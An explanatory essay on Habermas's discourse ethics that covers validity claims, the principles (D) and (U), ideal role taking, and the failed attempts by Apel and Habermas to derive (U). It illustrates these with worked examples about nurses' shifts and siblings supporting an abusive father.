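# Habermas's Discourse Ethics: Agreement on Norms Through Argument, the Objection from Care, Emotion and Context, and the Choice of Values for AI

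## What problem was discourse ethics meant to solve?

Discourse ethics is a theory of what makes a moral norm valid. The German philosophers Karl-Otto Apel (1922–2017) and Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) developed it, Apel from the 1960s and Habermas from the 1970s. On their view, a norm such as "keep your promises" is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in free and equal argument. Habermas offered a procedure for testing norms, whereas many moral theories supply a list of duties or a goal to pursue. He left the choice of norms to the people who would have to live by them.

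### Moral argument without a shared faith

People who share a religion can settle many moral disputes by asking what God commands. Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, an extract from his book *The Inclusion of the Other*, starts from societies that can no longer do this because their members hold different faiths or none and disagree about what a good life is. These people still argue about morals much as before. Someone who condemns the death penalty gives reasons rather than just reporting a distaste for it, and she thinks that people who disagree with her are mistaken. Habermas wanted to know whether she is still entitled to think so when she and her opponents no longer share the beliefs that used to support such reasons.

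Habermas works towards an answer through a stylised history in which people whose common way of life has broken down refuse to settle their conflicts by violence, or even by compromise. They first try to agree, through discussion, on a new, secular picture of the good life. This fails because each group's deepest convictions lead to a different picture, but they still want more than a truce. All they have left in common is that they are already deliberating with one another, and he proposes to find the standard of impartiality in the form of that deliberation. He rests his whole theory on this shared practice, which he admits is "a rather meager basis for justification".

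A sceptic would tell these people to give up, on the grounds that moral statements describe no facts and so cannot be true, false or justified. Habermas agrees that there is no order of moral facts independent of us, but he denies that justification needs one. Someone who asserts that something is true takes on an obligation to defend it with reasons, and someone who claims that a norm is right takes on a similar obligation. But when people agree after careful argument that a bridge is unsafe, their agreement is only a sign that it is, whereas their agreement that a norm deserves recognition helps to make it so. How far the analogy between truth and rightness holds is open to doubt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he never explained what it rests on.

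For Habermas, the sceptic's position also had political consequences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes his early attacks on "decisionism", the doctrine that values are subjective preferences that nobody can reason about. If that were true, leaders could only pick between competing values or add up the votes for each. Citizens could not persuade one another to see their values differently, and public debate would be pointless. He had a similar complaint about technocracy, in which experts look for efficient ways to achieve growth or security and nobody asks what sort people want.

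Habermas concedes that replacing faith with argument removes a powerful motive to do what is right, the believer's hope of salvation. Someone who has merely lost an argument about what is right knows that she has no good reason to act otherwise, but she may still do so.

### From Kant's test to agreement among all

In the eighteenth century, Immanuel Kant had offered a test for moral rules that did not rely on divine command. His categorical imperative requires a person to act only on a maxim, the rule behind an action, that he could also will as a universal law. Kant's best-known example is a man who wants to borrow money and promises to repay it, knowing that he cannot. If everyone in difficulty made such promises, nobody would believe them, and the man's promise would not get him the loan. He cannot will his maxim as a law for all, so he must not act on it. The imperative is categorical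 because it binds him whatever he wants.

Anyone can carry out this test alone. Habermas keeps the demand that a norm must hold for everybody, but he objects to testing it alone. Kant assumed that each of us can imagine everyone else's situation, which is plausible as long as people live in similar ways and want similar things. But an employer considering a rule against head coverings at work, for example, might imagine himself under the rule, find that it would not burden him, and assume the same of everyone else. A Sikh employee would describe the rule's effects quite differently, and the employer is unlikely to reach that description by thinking harder, so he needs to hear it from the employee.

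Habermas therefore has people test norms together in conversation instead of each testing them alone. He borrows a formula from the American philosopher Thomas McCarthy: instead of ascribing to all others a maxim that I can will as a universal law, I must submit it to them, so that we can find out together whether it holds for everyone. The test becomes what all can will in agreement, rather than what each person can will without contradiction. Habermas states this idea in two principles, the discourse principle (D) and the principle of universalisation (U).

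Habermas also has people examine the interests of those affected by a rule and its foreseeable effects on them. In Kant's example, the false promise fails because of its form, since the maxim defeats itself once everyone adopts it. For Habermas, it also matters that the lenders would be cheated and could not freely accept a rule that allows this. This addition is important because a rule can pass Kant's test of form and still treat some people badly.

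Habermas means an agreement that people reach because the same reasons convince them all. In a bargain, by contrast, each side consents for its own reasons and would have agreed to different terms had it been stronger. To support this distinction, he needs an account of two ways people can deal with one another.

### A request, a refusal and an argument

Ana and Ben are nurses on the same ward. Ana asks Ben, "Could you take my shift on Saturday? We're short of people, and I badly want to see my sister." She is making three validity claims, which are claims implicit in what she says that she could be called on to defend. She claims that it is true that the ward is short of people, that it is right for her to ask this of Ben, and that she is sincere in saying she wants to see her sister.

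Ben can refuse on any of these grounds. He may say that four nurses are already scheduled for Saturday, or that Ana has not said a kind word about her sister in years. Ana can answer the first objection by showing him the rota. People resolve small disagreements like this in everyday talk, and it can take only a minute. If Ben agrees because Ana's reasons satisfy him, they have engaged in communicative action, in which people coordinate by reaching an understanding that they can back with reasons.

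But suppose Ben says, "You all ask me because I have no children. I don't see why that means I owe you my weekends." Ana answers that parents cannot find childcare on a Saturday. They are now disputing a norm that the ward has silently relied on, rather than the shift itself. Habermas calls this kind of exchange discourse, a word he uses more narrowly than ordinary English, where it covers almost any talk or writing. People enter a discourse when somebody disputes a validity claim and the usual repairs fail, and they aim at an agreement that rests on reasons alone. Ana and Ben could reach such an agreement without showing that the norm is valid, since it also governs everybody else on the ward.

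Ana has other ways to get her Saturday off. She could offer Ben fifty euros, hint that she might tell the manager how often he comes in late, or lie that her sister is ill. These are all examples of strategic action, in which people coordinate by influencing one another through threats, rewards or manipulation. They may well get Ben to work on Saturday, but they would give him no more reason than before to think that childless nurses ought to cover the weekends.

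Ana's lie about the illness succeeds only because Ben thinks she is speaking sincerely. From examples like this, Habermas concluded that the strategic use of language is parasitic on its use to reach understanding, and that communicative action is therefore more basic. He needed a claim this strong because he hoped to show that people who talk to one another have already accepted certain standards of reason-giving. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most commentators think he failed to prove it. One of them, Uwe Steinhoff, even argues that the dependence goes the other way. Joseph Heath also rejects Habermas's proof, but offers a different argument that communicative action is more basic. Several critics add that strategic action need not be selfish, since Ana might bribe Ben for the sake of the patients.

 

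Another difficulty concerns the step from understanding to agreement. Habermas held that we understand an utterance when we know what would make it acceptable. But Ben understands Ana's request and still turns it down. Heath infers that only the claim to truth helps to fix what an utterance means, so a person can understand a claim to rightness without knowing how anyone would justify it. If he is right, the distinctions between kinds of action and kinds of claim remain useful, but there is less reason to hope that moral commitments can be derived from the use of language alone.

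### Moral, ethical and pragmatic questions

Between 1988 and 1991 Habermas narrowed the theory's scope by separating three questions that can all be asked with the English word "should", and the ward can provide an example of each.

The manager who has to staff Saturdays within a fixed budget faces a pragmatic question about which means best serve the ends she already has. Ben faces an ethical question when he wonders whether he wants to be someone who gives his free time to his work. His answer depends on his history and on what he cares about, and it need not suit anyone else. Groups face ethical questions too, as when a hospital founded by nuns considers what its tradition requires today. Whether the ward may load its weekend shifts onto childless staff is a moral question, because it concerns what is equally good for all. Habermas expects a moral question to have an answer that everyone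 has reason to accept, and he does not allow ethical values to outweigh that answer.

The division makes the original problem look manageable. As McCarthy explains in his introduction to Habermas's *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1990), philosophers who take pluralism seriously have to stop telling everyone how to live, but they can still work on a much narrower theory of justice. The division also made the name "discourse ethics" misleading, since the theory is about morality in this restricted sense. Habermas said that "discourse theory of morality" would have been more accurate, but the old name stuck.

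Critics including Hilary Putnam and Seyla Benhabib doubt that anyone can separate the moral from the ethical so sharply. The nurses' dispute gives this doubt some support. To decide whether the rota treats people equally, the nurses have to compare a free weekend with time for one's children, and those with different views of family life will weigh the two differently. Habermas himself acknowledged a "remnant of the good at the core of the right", but he did not think it blurred the distinction.

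### The two philosophers and the main texts

Habermas grew up in a family that had adapted passively to the Nazi regime. At fifteen he had to help man the defences on the western front, and soon afterwards he learned of the regime's crimes from broadcasts of the Nuremberg trials. He later connected his interest in communication with the difficulty he had speaking as a child after operations on a cleft palate. He worked as an assistant to the philosopher Theodor W. Adorno in Frankfurt and held a chair there for much of his career. Apel, who like Habermas had studied in Bonn under Erich Rothacker, taught in Frankfurt from 1972 to 1990. Unlike Habermas, Apel wanted an "ultimate justification" of the theory's basic norms. Habermas died in Starnberg, near Munich, on 14 March 2026, according to his publisher's notice, *On the Passing of Jürgen Habermas* (Suhrkamp, 2026).

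Habermas developed discourse ethics over several books, and no single one contains the settled version. *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981) gives the account of language and action. The founding essay, "Discourse Ethics: Notes on a Program of Philosophical Justification", appeared in German in 1983 and in English in 1990, in *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action*. *Justification and Application* (German 1991, English 1993) distinguishes moral, ethical and pragmatic questions. *Between Facts and Norms* (German 1992, English 1996) extends the theory to law and democracy, and *The Inclusion of the Other* (German 1996, English 1998) returns to the justification of the moral point of view.

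Critics who draw on the psychologist Carol Gilligan, including Benhabib, object that people who test norms by what everyone could accept overlook care for particular people and the emotions that alert us to their needs. Others object that a person cannot work out what to do in a particular situation from a norm general enough for everyone to accept.

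## How does the procedure test a norm?

Both groups of critics object to a procedure, and their complaints are easier to judge with a concrete dispute. In a new example, three siblings disagree about whether grown-up children must support their elderly parents. Ana lives near their father and would do most of the caring. Ben lives abroad and could send money. Their father abused Chloe throughout her childhood, and she wants nothing to do with him. Habermas would have them argue under certain rules and accept a norm only if it meets the conditions in (D) and (U).

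### The rules of discourse

Habermas took his best-known list of rules from the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the list begins with the rule that anyone who can speak and act may take part. Everyone may question or introduce any assertion, and express attitudes, desires and needs. No internal or external coercion may keep a speaker from using these rights.

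Under these rules Chloe has a place in the argument even though she has broken with the family. She may question whether children owe their parents anything, though Ana has never doubted that they do. She may also talk about what she needs as well as what she thinks is right. If the father threatens to disinherit anyone who mentions the abuse, he is using external coercion. Internal coercion is harder to spot. Chloe might be free to speak and still say nothing, because she learned as a child that contradicting him was dangerous.

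The list is only a sample, and Habermas never gave a complete one. He also expected people to obey basic logic, to use words consistently, to assert only what they believe, and to justify an assertion on request or explain why they will not. Alexy (1988), in *Problems of Discourse Theory*, describes his own longer list, which includes rules about weighing consequences and about examining how people came by their moral convictions. Ben could use the last kind of rule to ask whether Ana believes in an unconditional duty only because their father taught her to.

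In the 1996 text, Habermas names four features of argument as the most important. Nobody who could make a relevant contribution is excluded, all participants have an equal chance to contribute, they mean what they say, and they answer yes or no only because of the reasons given. People can satisfy some of these demands only approximately. Ben can refrain from lying, but nobody could hear out everyone affected by a rule about elderly parents.

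### The two principles, clause by clause

In the 1983 wording of (D), norms can claim to be valid only if they meet, or could meet, with the approval of everyone affected as participants in a practical discourse, a discourse about what people ought to do. In 1992, Habermas widened (D) to cover every kind of norm for action, including laws. His 1996 wording is close to that of 1983, but mentions only norms that *could* win everyone's acceptance. (D) gives the siblings a condition that a valid norm would have to meet, but it does not show them how to argue for one or guarantee that any exist.

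Habermas introduced (U) as the rule of argument that makes agreement possible. In 1983 he wrote that a norm is valid only if all those affected can accept the consequences and side effects they expect its general observance to have for satisfying everyone's interests, and they prefer these consequences to those of the known alternatives. In 1996 he wrote that a norm is valid when all concerned could accept, jointly and without coercion, the foreseeable consequences and side effects of its general observance for each individual's interests and value-orientations.

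"General observance" means that people examine a rule as a common practice. The siblings have to ask what would happen if children everywhere supported their parents, not whether Ana should visit her father on Sunday. A weakness of this test is that a rule can work well when everyone follows it and still ruin someone who follows it when others do not.

Side effects are unintended results. Parents who can count on their children may save less for old age, and governments may build fewer care homes. The siblings only have to consider the effects they can foresee, so they may have to reopen the question when they learn more.

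In 1983 Habermas mentioned only people's interests. He later added their value-orientations, meaning their views of what makes a life good. A daughter who regards caring for her father as a religious duty has more than money at stake in the rule. Habermas wanted such convictions to enter the argument so that the argument would not marginalise the worldviews of particular people or groups. This qualifies his separation of moral from ethical questions. The siblings have to consider their ethical convictions, but none of them can settle the moral question by appealing to such a conviction alone.

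The word "jointly" rules out a bargain, in which each side accepts the norm for its own reasons. The father may begin with "I need help", which motivates him because the need is his own. To convince his children, he has to find a reason that holds from any position, such as that old people who cannot look after themselves need somebody's help. The words "without coercion" rule out acceptance that the father obtains through threats.

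The 1983 wording required a comparison with alternatives, so a rule could not pass merely because it was better than no rule at all. The 1996 wording omits this comparison. The omission seems to matter little, since anyone in a discourse may still propose another rule, and the existence of a better rule is a good reason to reject the one under discussion.

A change in the logic of (U) matters more. In 1983 Habermas stated a condition that every valid norm has to fulfil, so a norm could fulfil it and still be invalid. In 1996 he wrote that a norm is valid *when* the condition holds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy renders as "if and only if". On that reading, everyone's free and joint acceptance is enough to make a norm morally valid.

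### Ideal role taking

The siblings have to look at a rule from each position in turn to find out what everyone could accept. Habermas took this idea from the American philosopher and social psychologist George Herbert Mead, who called it ideal role taking. Mead asked the person making a moral judgement to put herself in the place of everyone an action or norm would affect. In *Morality and Ethical Life*, Habermas (1988) turns this private exercise into a public one, in which all participants take up one another's positions at the same time. If Ana imagines that Chloe only wants to save money, Chloe can correct her.

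Corrections can also go the other way. The father may describe what he did to Chloe as strict discipline, and if Ana adopted his view of himself, she would have to call it that too. Habermas therefore requires participants to have empathy and also to be willing to revise how they describe themselves and others. Ana can take her father's fear of dying alone seriously while telling him that "discipline" is the wrong word.

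Everyone keeps the right to refuse during role taking. Habermas says a genuine agreement depends on both each person's freedom to say yes or no and her effort to get beyond a self-centred point of view. If Chloe were not free to refuse, the family might report an agreement, but it would not be everyone's. If all four considered only themselves, they would probably never find a rule that deserved everyone's consent.

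The siblings still need a proposal to examine, because (U) does not supply one. *Habermas’ Theory of Discourse Ethics* quotes his remark that practical discourse is a procedure for testing hypothetical norms, "not for producing justified norms". The proposals come from people's upbringing, their religion, their country's laws and their existing quarrels. Habermas compared (U) with the principle of induction, which scientists use to get from particular observations to a general hypothesis. The siblings similarly use (U) to get from a rule's effects on each person to a judgement about whether the rule is valid, and like the scientists, they have to bring the material themselves.

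Alexy sees an advantage in starting from whatever convictions people hold. A theorist who built moral norms into the procedure would have to defend them against every objection, and there is no reason to assume his convictions are more correct than the participants'. If he has a good argument, he can join the discussion and make it. The disadvantage is that people can only test rules that somebody has thought of. If nobody proposes an exemption for Chloe, the family may see that a rule without exceptions is unacceptable but have nothing better to replace it with.

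### The "ideal speech situation"

In the early 1970s Habermas used the term "ideal speech situation" for a conversation that fully meets the conditions of fair argument. He came to regret the phrase because it seemed to describe a future society or a state people ought to bring about. He had meant it as shorthand for the assumptions people make whenever they argue seriously. When Ana tries to convince Ben with reasons, she treats him as free to disagree and herself as open to correction, although she knows they are both tired and their father is listening in the next room.

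Habermas admits that these assumptions are partly contrary to fact, but people who argue make them anyway and can use them to criticise the agreements they reach. Suppose Ana learns that Chloe agreed to a rule only because she was afraid. Ana had assumed the agreement rested on reasons, so she now has grounds for setting it aside and starting again, even if she has never seen a perfect conversation.

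Alexy takes the idealisation literally. He imagines a discourse with unlimited time, unlimited participation and no constraints, whose members are perfectly clear, fully informed, free of prejudice and completely willing to change roles. They would have to be immortal, and would hardly resemble the real people whose disputes the theory is about. Alexy answers that the discussion could begin with real people, who would approach the ideal as they learned. But he does not think even they would be sure to agree, because nobody can predict what real people would think under such unreal conditions, and some differences over values might survive any amount of argument. If they did agree, a new argument might still upset the result. The ideal is therefore only an uncertain test of what is right, though Alexy insists that it can still be useful.

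### A rule on supporting elderly parents

Suppose the family now has three proposals. Rule 1 requires every child to contribute. Rule 2 exempts a child whom the parent has gravely wronged, and the other children take on that child's share. Under Rule 3, children have no duty to contribute. Each rule would apply to all families, so Ana, Ben, Chloe and the father each stand for everyone in a similar position. The invented numbers in the table show how well each person would fare, all things considered, if people generally followed the rule.

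| Rule | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Father | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. All children contribute | 6 | 6 | −1 | 7 | 18 | −1 |
| 2. Exemption for a child gravely wronged | 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 17 | 2 |
| 3. No duty | 0 | 3 | 2 | −3 | 2 | −3 |

Ana does badly under Rule 3 because she lives nearby and would end up caring for her father alone. Ben does worse under Rule 2 than under Rule 1 because he would have to pay part of Chloe's share.

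Someone who wants the greatest total welfare will choose Rule 1, by 18 to 17. Rule 1 also wins a majority vote, since Ana, Ben and the father all do better under it than under either of the others.

If Chloe says only that Rule 1 would make her miserable, the others can weigh her misery against their own gains. She has a stronger argument against Ana's belief that children owe their parents support in return for the care they received, because her father did her lasting harm instead. If Ana then appeals to his need, Chloe can agree that somebody should help him but point out that his need doesn't make his victim responsible for helping. Under Rule 2, he would get help without her. She can also object that under Rule 1 a parent keeps his claim on a child whatever he has done to her.

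Chloe's objection does not depend on who she is. Ana can see that she would have the same objection if their father had abused her instead of Chloe, and even he might see this once he has stopped calling what he did discipline.

Ben objects that Rule 2 would make him pay more because of what his father did, though Ben never hurt anyone. He also asks who will decide whether a wrong was grave, since a brother who dislikes paying could invent one. Anyone in Ben's position could give these reasons, so the others have to answer them. They may reply that Ben would lose some money, whereas Chloe would have to serve the man who abused her. They may also improve the rule by limiting what any one child must pay or by requiring some evidence of the wrong. Ben might suggest that taxpayers cover Chloe's share. That would be a fourth rule to test, and taxpayers would be among the people affected.

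A rule can pass (U) even if some people would prefer another. If everyone had to like the same rule best, no rule in the table would pass, because Chloe does worse under Rule 1 than under the other two, while Ana, Ben and the father do best under Rule 1. Ben can accept Rule 2, although it leaves him two points worse off than Rule 1, if he comes to think he had no good reason for placing the burden on Chloe. On the reasons given so far, Rule 1 fails, and an amended Rule 2 is the best candidate. An imaginary argument cannot establish more than that, since real people in these positions may have reasons nobody has thought of.

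The figures can help the family notice that Chloe is badly off under Rule 1, but they do not show what is wrong with treating her that way. Suppose the rule hurt her a little more, so that she scored −3 instead of −1. The total for Rule 1 would fall from 18 to 16, and someone who goes by total welfare would have to switch to Rule 2, even though nobody had offered a new argument. Under (U), Chloe's objection to Rule 1 was already good when the total was 18.

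Bargainers would ask what happens if the talks fail. Suppose that children would then have no duty, as under Rule 3. Chloe would veto Rule 1, since it would take her from 2 to −1. She would lose nothing under Rule 2 and the other three would gain, so they might well settle on it. But the father would need a deal much more than Ben would, because without one he would drop from 6 to −3 and Ben only from 4 to 3. Ben could therefore threaten to walk away unless the others let him pay less. If the law already imposed Rule 1, Ana, Ben and the father could refuse to change it. Chloe would then have no veto, though her reasons would be as good as before.

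A principle of helping whoever is worst off favours Rule 2, where the lowest score is 2. Chloe reaches the same conclusion for a different reason. If she had become rich and largely recovered, she might score 5 under Rule 1 and 6 under Rule 2. The lowest score would then be 5 under Rule 1 and 4 (Ben's) under Rule 2, so the principle would favour Rule 1. Chloe could still say that her father had forfeited his claim on her.

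The American philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own positions in society. McCarthy, in his introduction to Habermas's 1990 book, points out that one person could make such a choice alone. Habermas considers the veil unnecessary because he expects fair argument to make people impartial even though they know who they are. Behind the veil, Chloe would know that some fathers abuse their children but not that hers had abused her, so she could not tell the others what it would be like to have to support him.

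A sceptical reader may feel that the reasons, rather than the discussion, now determine whether a norm is valid. If Chloe's argument is good, Rule 1 is wrong whether or not the family ever talks, and if Ben refuses to see this, (U) gives the others no way to show that he is being unreasonable. Alexy accepts part of this objection, saying that discourse theory presupposes that people can generally tell good reasons from bad ones, much as a democratic constitution presupposes that citizens can take part in politics. But he denies that good reasons are already available before people argue when their interests conflict, because people can change their view of their own interests as they argue. Chloe might want something different from her father if he admitted what he had done. Until the family has talked, nobody knows how much weight her wish to avoid him should have. This is a fair answer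 for disputes in which people do change in this way, but it is less convincing for Chloe's claim that a victim owes her abuser nothing, which looks like a good reason from the start.

Alexy and Habermas also differ over what follows if the family never agrees. Suppose everyone has kept to the rules of discourse, and Ben still supports Rule 1 while Chloe supports Rule 2. Alexy would call both rules correct relative to that discussion and tell the family to keep looking for a single answer. Under Habermas's stricter (U), the family has not shown either rule to be valid, because neither has everyone's acceptance. If they agree on Rule 2, they will still have to work out how it applies when it conflicts with another duty. Someone who cares only about the total of 18 can also ask why she should accept (U) at all. Habermas replies that she has already committed herself to it by joining the argument.

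## Can the principle of universalisation be derived from the rules of argument?

Suppose the siblings' cousin Dora supports Rule 1, which makes even Chloe contribute, because it gives the greatest total welfare. Dora is willing to argue with anyone, but she sees no reason to judge rules by (U). Habermas thought that anyone who argues relies on certain rules of argument, and that (U) follows from these together with a modest idea of what it means to justify a norm. If he was right, Dora could reject (U) only by giving up argument altogether.

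### Performative contradiction

A speaker commits a performative contradiction when what she says conflicts with what she has to presuppose in order to say it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Moore's paradox, "It is raining, but I don't believe it." The sentence could be true, since it can rain while the speaker believes it is dry. But nobody can sincerely assert it, because a speaker who asserts that it is raining presents herself as believing what she then says she doesn't believe.

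Habermas used such contradictions to look for the rules of discourse. Suppose Ana says, "We convinced Chloe that Rule 1 was fair by threatening her." The threat may have made Chloe give in, but "convinced" is the wrong word because it implies that she agreed for a reason. Ana therefore cannot claim to have won an argument while admitting to the threat, which suggests that a ban on coercion is among the rules people accept when they argue.

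### Apel's ultimate justification

Apel thought that performative contradictions could also prove the rules correct. His essay in *The Communicative Ethics Controversy* (Benhabib and Dallmayr 1990) starts from an old difficulty. Anyone who justifies a principle by deriving it from something else can be asked to justify that too. She must then keep giving reasons for ever, argue in a circle, or stop without giving further reasons.

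Apel replies that this trilemma affects only justifications that derive one thing from another. He instead asks people to reflect on what they already rely on when they argue. Someone who says "I hereby assert as true that I do not exist" refutes himself. Apel thinks someone also refutes himself if he asserts that he need not recognise all possible participants in argument as having equal rights, because he is asking all of them to accept his assertion on its merits.

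According to Kettner's *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas. A Realistic Relaunch*, Apel holds that a claim is ultimately justified when anyone who argues against it commits a performative contradiction and anyone who tries to deduce it has to assume it. Apel takes this circularity, which would be a defect in an ordinary proof, as a sign that people cannot do without the claim, because they rely on it in every proof they attempt.

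Habermas accepted the test but not Apel's conclusion. He thought performative contradictions help us identify the rules of discourse but do not justify them. If Dora cannot deny a rule without contradicting herself, she has learned something about what she is doing when she argues, but the rule might still be a false assumption that she cannot avoid making. Habermas also denied that any moral norm follows directly from the rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Christoph Lumer found that Habermas had tried an ultimate justification in the manuscript of his 1983 book and then dropped it. Rapic (2019) notes in *Normativität und Geschichte* that Habermas came to think nobody could provide one. He was still raising problems with Apel's argument in *Da semântica formal à pragmática transcendental* (2020), an essay on his friend's work.

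Both philosophers' reasoning applies only to people who argue. If Dora walks away instead of arguing, she doesn't contradict herself, but she also gives nobody a reason to agree with her.

### The derivation of 1983

Habermas's own plan was to derive (U) logically from two premises, the rules of discourse and "a weak idea of normative justification". The idea is weak in that it takes no side on which norms are justified. With the intermediate steps filled in, the argument runs roughly as follows:

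1. Anyone who argues seriously presupposes the rules of discourse, under which everyone may speak and nobody is under coercion.
2. To justify a norm is to show with reasons that people ought to adopt it.
3. So anyone who tries to justify a norm presupposes that it could survive an argument in which everyone may speak and nobody is under coercion.
4. A norm can survive such an argument only if everyone affected could freely accept the consequences of its general observance for everyone's interests.
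5. So anyone who tries to justify a norm has already accepted (U).

The fourth line does not follow from the others. Suppose Dora lets everyone speak and threatens nobody. She asks Chloe how much Rule 1 would hurt her, believes the answer, and gives Chloe's loss the same weight as anyone else's. She then argues that Rule 1 is right because it gives the higher total. Chloe disagrees, but Dora has kept every rule of discourse. To show that Dora is wrong, Habermas has to add that a norm is invalid if someone affected has good reason to refuse it, however much the others gain, and that is very nearly the principle he set out to prove.

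Habermas could have got the missing step from (D), which makes a norm's validity depend on everyone's agreement. But in 1983 he meant to infer (D) from (U), so he could not also use (D) as a premise in deriving (U).

Another gap is that (U) requires people to consider interests, but nothing in the first two lines explains why they must. Suppose Ben argues that children must support their parents because God commands it, and all his relatives share his faith and find this convincing. They have justified the rule to one another without discussing how it would affect anybody's interests. Joseph Heath raises the related objection that (U) grounds moral validity in interests, whereas Habermas's theory otherwise leaves it to the participants to decide what counts as a good reason. Abizadeh (2005) reports this objection and defends (U) against it in *In Defence of the Universalization Principle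 in Discourse Ethics*.

William Rehg, a follower of Habermas, tried to repair the derivation. He spelled out the two premises more fully and added an assumption about the context in which people argue, which he considered fairly innocuous. Such an assumption could help. If the siblings are arguing because their interests conflict, and they want a settlement that will convince each of them, they have to discuss what the rule would do to each of them, and they cannot ignore Chloe's refusal. But Dora wants the rule that does the most good, and may not be looking for a settlement that convinces everyone. She would be sorry if Chloe remained unconvinced, but would not change her mind. An assumption strong enough to cover Dora would no longer be innocuous.

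According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, none of Habermas's followers, except possibly Rehg, thinks the logical derivation works. Habermas's critics don't think it works either.

### Do the rules of argument bind people outside it?

A chess player has to let her opponent move in turn, but only until the game ends. Similarly, Dora might hear Chloe out courteously and then treat Chloe as she had always planned to.

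Apel anticipates this objection and answers that argument has a special status among activities, because a disputed claim from any other activity can be justified only by arguing about it. If Dora and Chloe quarrel over money and want a justified answer rather than a deal or a fight, they have to argue, and so have to follow the rules of argument. Apel adds that anyone who asks whether ethics is binding shows by asking that she wants a justified answer.

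Apel does not conclude that people should always act as if others were following the same rules. Two politicians negotiating disarmament may both sincerely accept discourse ethics, but neither can be certain that the other does, and each is responsible for a whole country. He thinks it would be irresponsible of them to forget this.

On his answer, Dora must turn to argument if she wants to justify how she treats Chloe, but this does not establish that she owes Chloe the same things outside the argument as within it. Velasco (2020), in *O debate Habermas versus Apel sobre a ética do discurso*, finds that the debate between Habermas and Apel mixes up several issues, and she separates questions about what arguers presuppose from those about moral obligations.

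Habermas largely agrees with the objection. He holds that the rules of discourse impose duties on people only as participants in argument, and that a moral obligation comes from a norm they have tested by argument. Dora's duty to let Chloe speak therefore does not imply a duty to support her or to leave her in peace. But if Habermas cannot derive moral duties directly from the rules, he depends entirely on (U) to connect them, which makes the gap in the derivation of (U) more serious.

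### Is equal respect already in the premises?

A council of village elders might argue carefully among themselves and never think of including a woman or a servant. Habermas would say that they are ignoring a presupposition of their own practice, because an outsider might have a reason as good as any of theirs. The elders could reply that they exclude nobody with anything relevant to say. Showing that they are wrong about this would take evidence about what outsiders know. But the claim that they owe every person a hearing is a moral conviction, and it does not come from analysing how the elders argue.

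Benhabib thinks Habermas should state this conviction openly. She proposes a "weak justification programme" with two moral premises. The first, universal respect, requires people to recognise everyone capable of speech and action as a participant in moral conversation. The second, egalitarian reciprocity, requires them to give one another the same rights in that conversation, such as the right to raise a new topic or ask for reasons. She would keep (D), supported by these premises, and drop (U) as redundant. Martínez (2023), in *La justificación de la ética del discurso de Habermas*, reports that Apel and the American philosopher Charles Larmore also think (D) already contains what (U) is supposed to add.

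In the 1990s Habermas separated the two principles more clearly. Martínez explains that in the later version only (U), not (D), requires equal consideration of everyone's interests. (U) was therefore no longer redundant, but it was also harder to derive, because (D) now contained less to derive it from. Kettner concluded that the original project of deriving the moral point of view from the conditions for successful communication had in effect disappeared.

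Benhabib's proposal also has a drawback. Habermas had hoped to answer moral sceptics from premises that even they must accept. Benhabib has no such premises, so if the elders reject universal respect, she can only give them moral reasons to change their minds. But the 1983 argument does not refute the elders either, so she gives up only the hope of such an answer.

### Is any derivation possible?

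In *Modernity and morality in Habermas's discourse ethics*, Gordon Finlayson (2000) argues that the proposed derivation is impossible, not just incomplete. Habermas's programme required him to derive a moral principle formally from non-moral principles. The elders and Dora show how hard this is. If Habermas includes equal respect among the presuppositions of argument, the elders can say that he has assumed what he wanted to prove. If he leaves it out, they can accept his premises and go on as before. Even someone who already counts everyone equally, as Dora does, can decline to accept (U).

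Ndayambaje (2017), in *What Goes Wrong in Habermas's Pragmatic Justification of (U)?*, traces the failure to the "fiduciary" nature of the presuppositions, meaning that people take them on trust. When Ana claims that Rule 2 is right for everyone, she trusts that anyone who heard her reasons could come to agree. Ndayambaje also distinguishes perspectival from comprehensive universalisation. Ana can universalise from her own perspective by asserting that the rule holds for all. Establishing that it holds from everyone's perspective is much harder, and making the claim in good faith is not enough to do so.

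His doctoral thesis, *L’apprentissage participatif comme voie de validation normative* (Ndayambaje, 2014), argues more radically that people always judge from within a particular context and cannot tell which interests everyone could share, so they cannot reach a rational consensus on universal norms. Ndayambaje also asks why they need universal norms at all. Moral arguments begin with a quarrel in a particular place, and Habermas says their purpose is to restore an agreement that has broken down. A rule that satisfied the people who had quarrelled would seem to be enough.

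Habermas can use the siblings' case to give a fair answer to that last question. Chloe's reason for refusing Rule 1 applies to anyone whose parent abused them, and Ben's idea of using taxes would affect people outside the family, so the siblings soon have to think about more than their own quarrel. The claim that people cannot identify shared interests also seems too strong. Ana may misjudge what others could accept, but they can correct her, and Habermas never promised certainty. Ndayambaje's distinction is more damaging to the derivation. Even if everyone who argues trusts that agreement is possible, it does not follow that there is any norm on which they would all agree.

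### The version of 1996

In 1996 Habermas reversed the order and argued from (D) to (U). The people in his stylised history share only the practice of deliberation. They first adopt (D), which turns the form of this practice into a standard for norms. At this stage (D) is only a hypothesis, and it does not specify what kind of argument could justify a norm.

Next, these people need a rule for arguing about norms, and they propose (U), which they reach by abduction. Abduction is reasoning from something that needs explaining to a hypothesis that would explain it, as when a doctor sees a rash and suspects measles. Habermas says that (D) inspires the proposal but does not entail it. The participants may be content with (U) as long as it proves useful and doesn't lead to results they find counterintuitive, and he expects them to use it to select norms such as human rights.

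This more modest claim leaves room for competing principles. Dora can propose that people choose whatever rule gives the greatest total welfare, and point out that her principle would support many of the same familiar norms. The participants would then have to compare the two principles on cases where they give different answers. Chloe's case counts in favour of (U) for anyone who finds it wrong to make her support the man who abused her, though Dora will say that their intuitions are mistaken.

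Habermas thinks the participants could stop here but a moral theorist should not, because the people who proposed (U) might have built the prejudices of their own culture into it. His last step is to defend (U) by appealing to the four presuppositions of argument he considers most important. Since nobody who could contribute is excluded, and all have an equal chance to contribute, he infers that only reasons that give equal weight to everyone's interests and values can influence the outcome. Since there is no deception or coercion, only reasons can settle the matter. Finally, since the participants expect one another to aim at agreement, they can accept a norm only jointly. These inferences bring him very close to (U).

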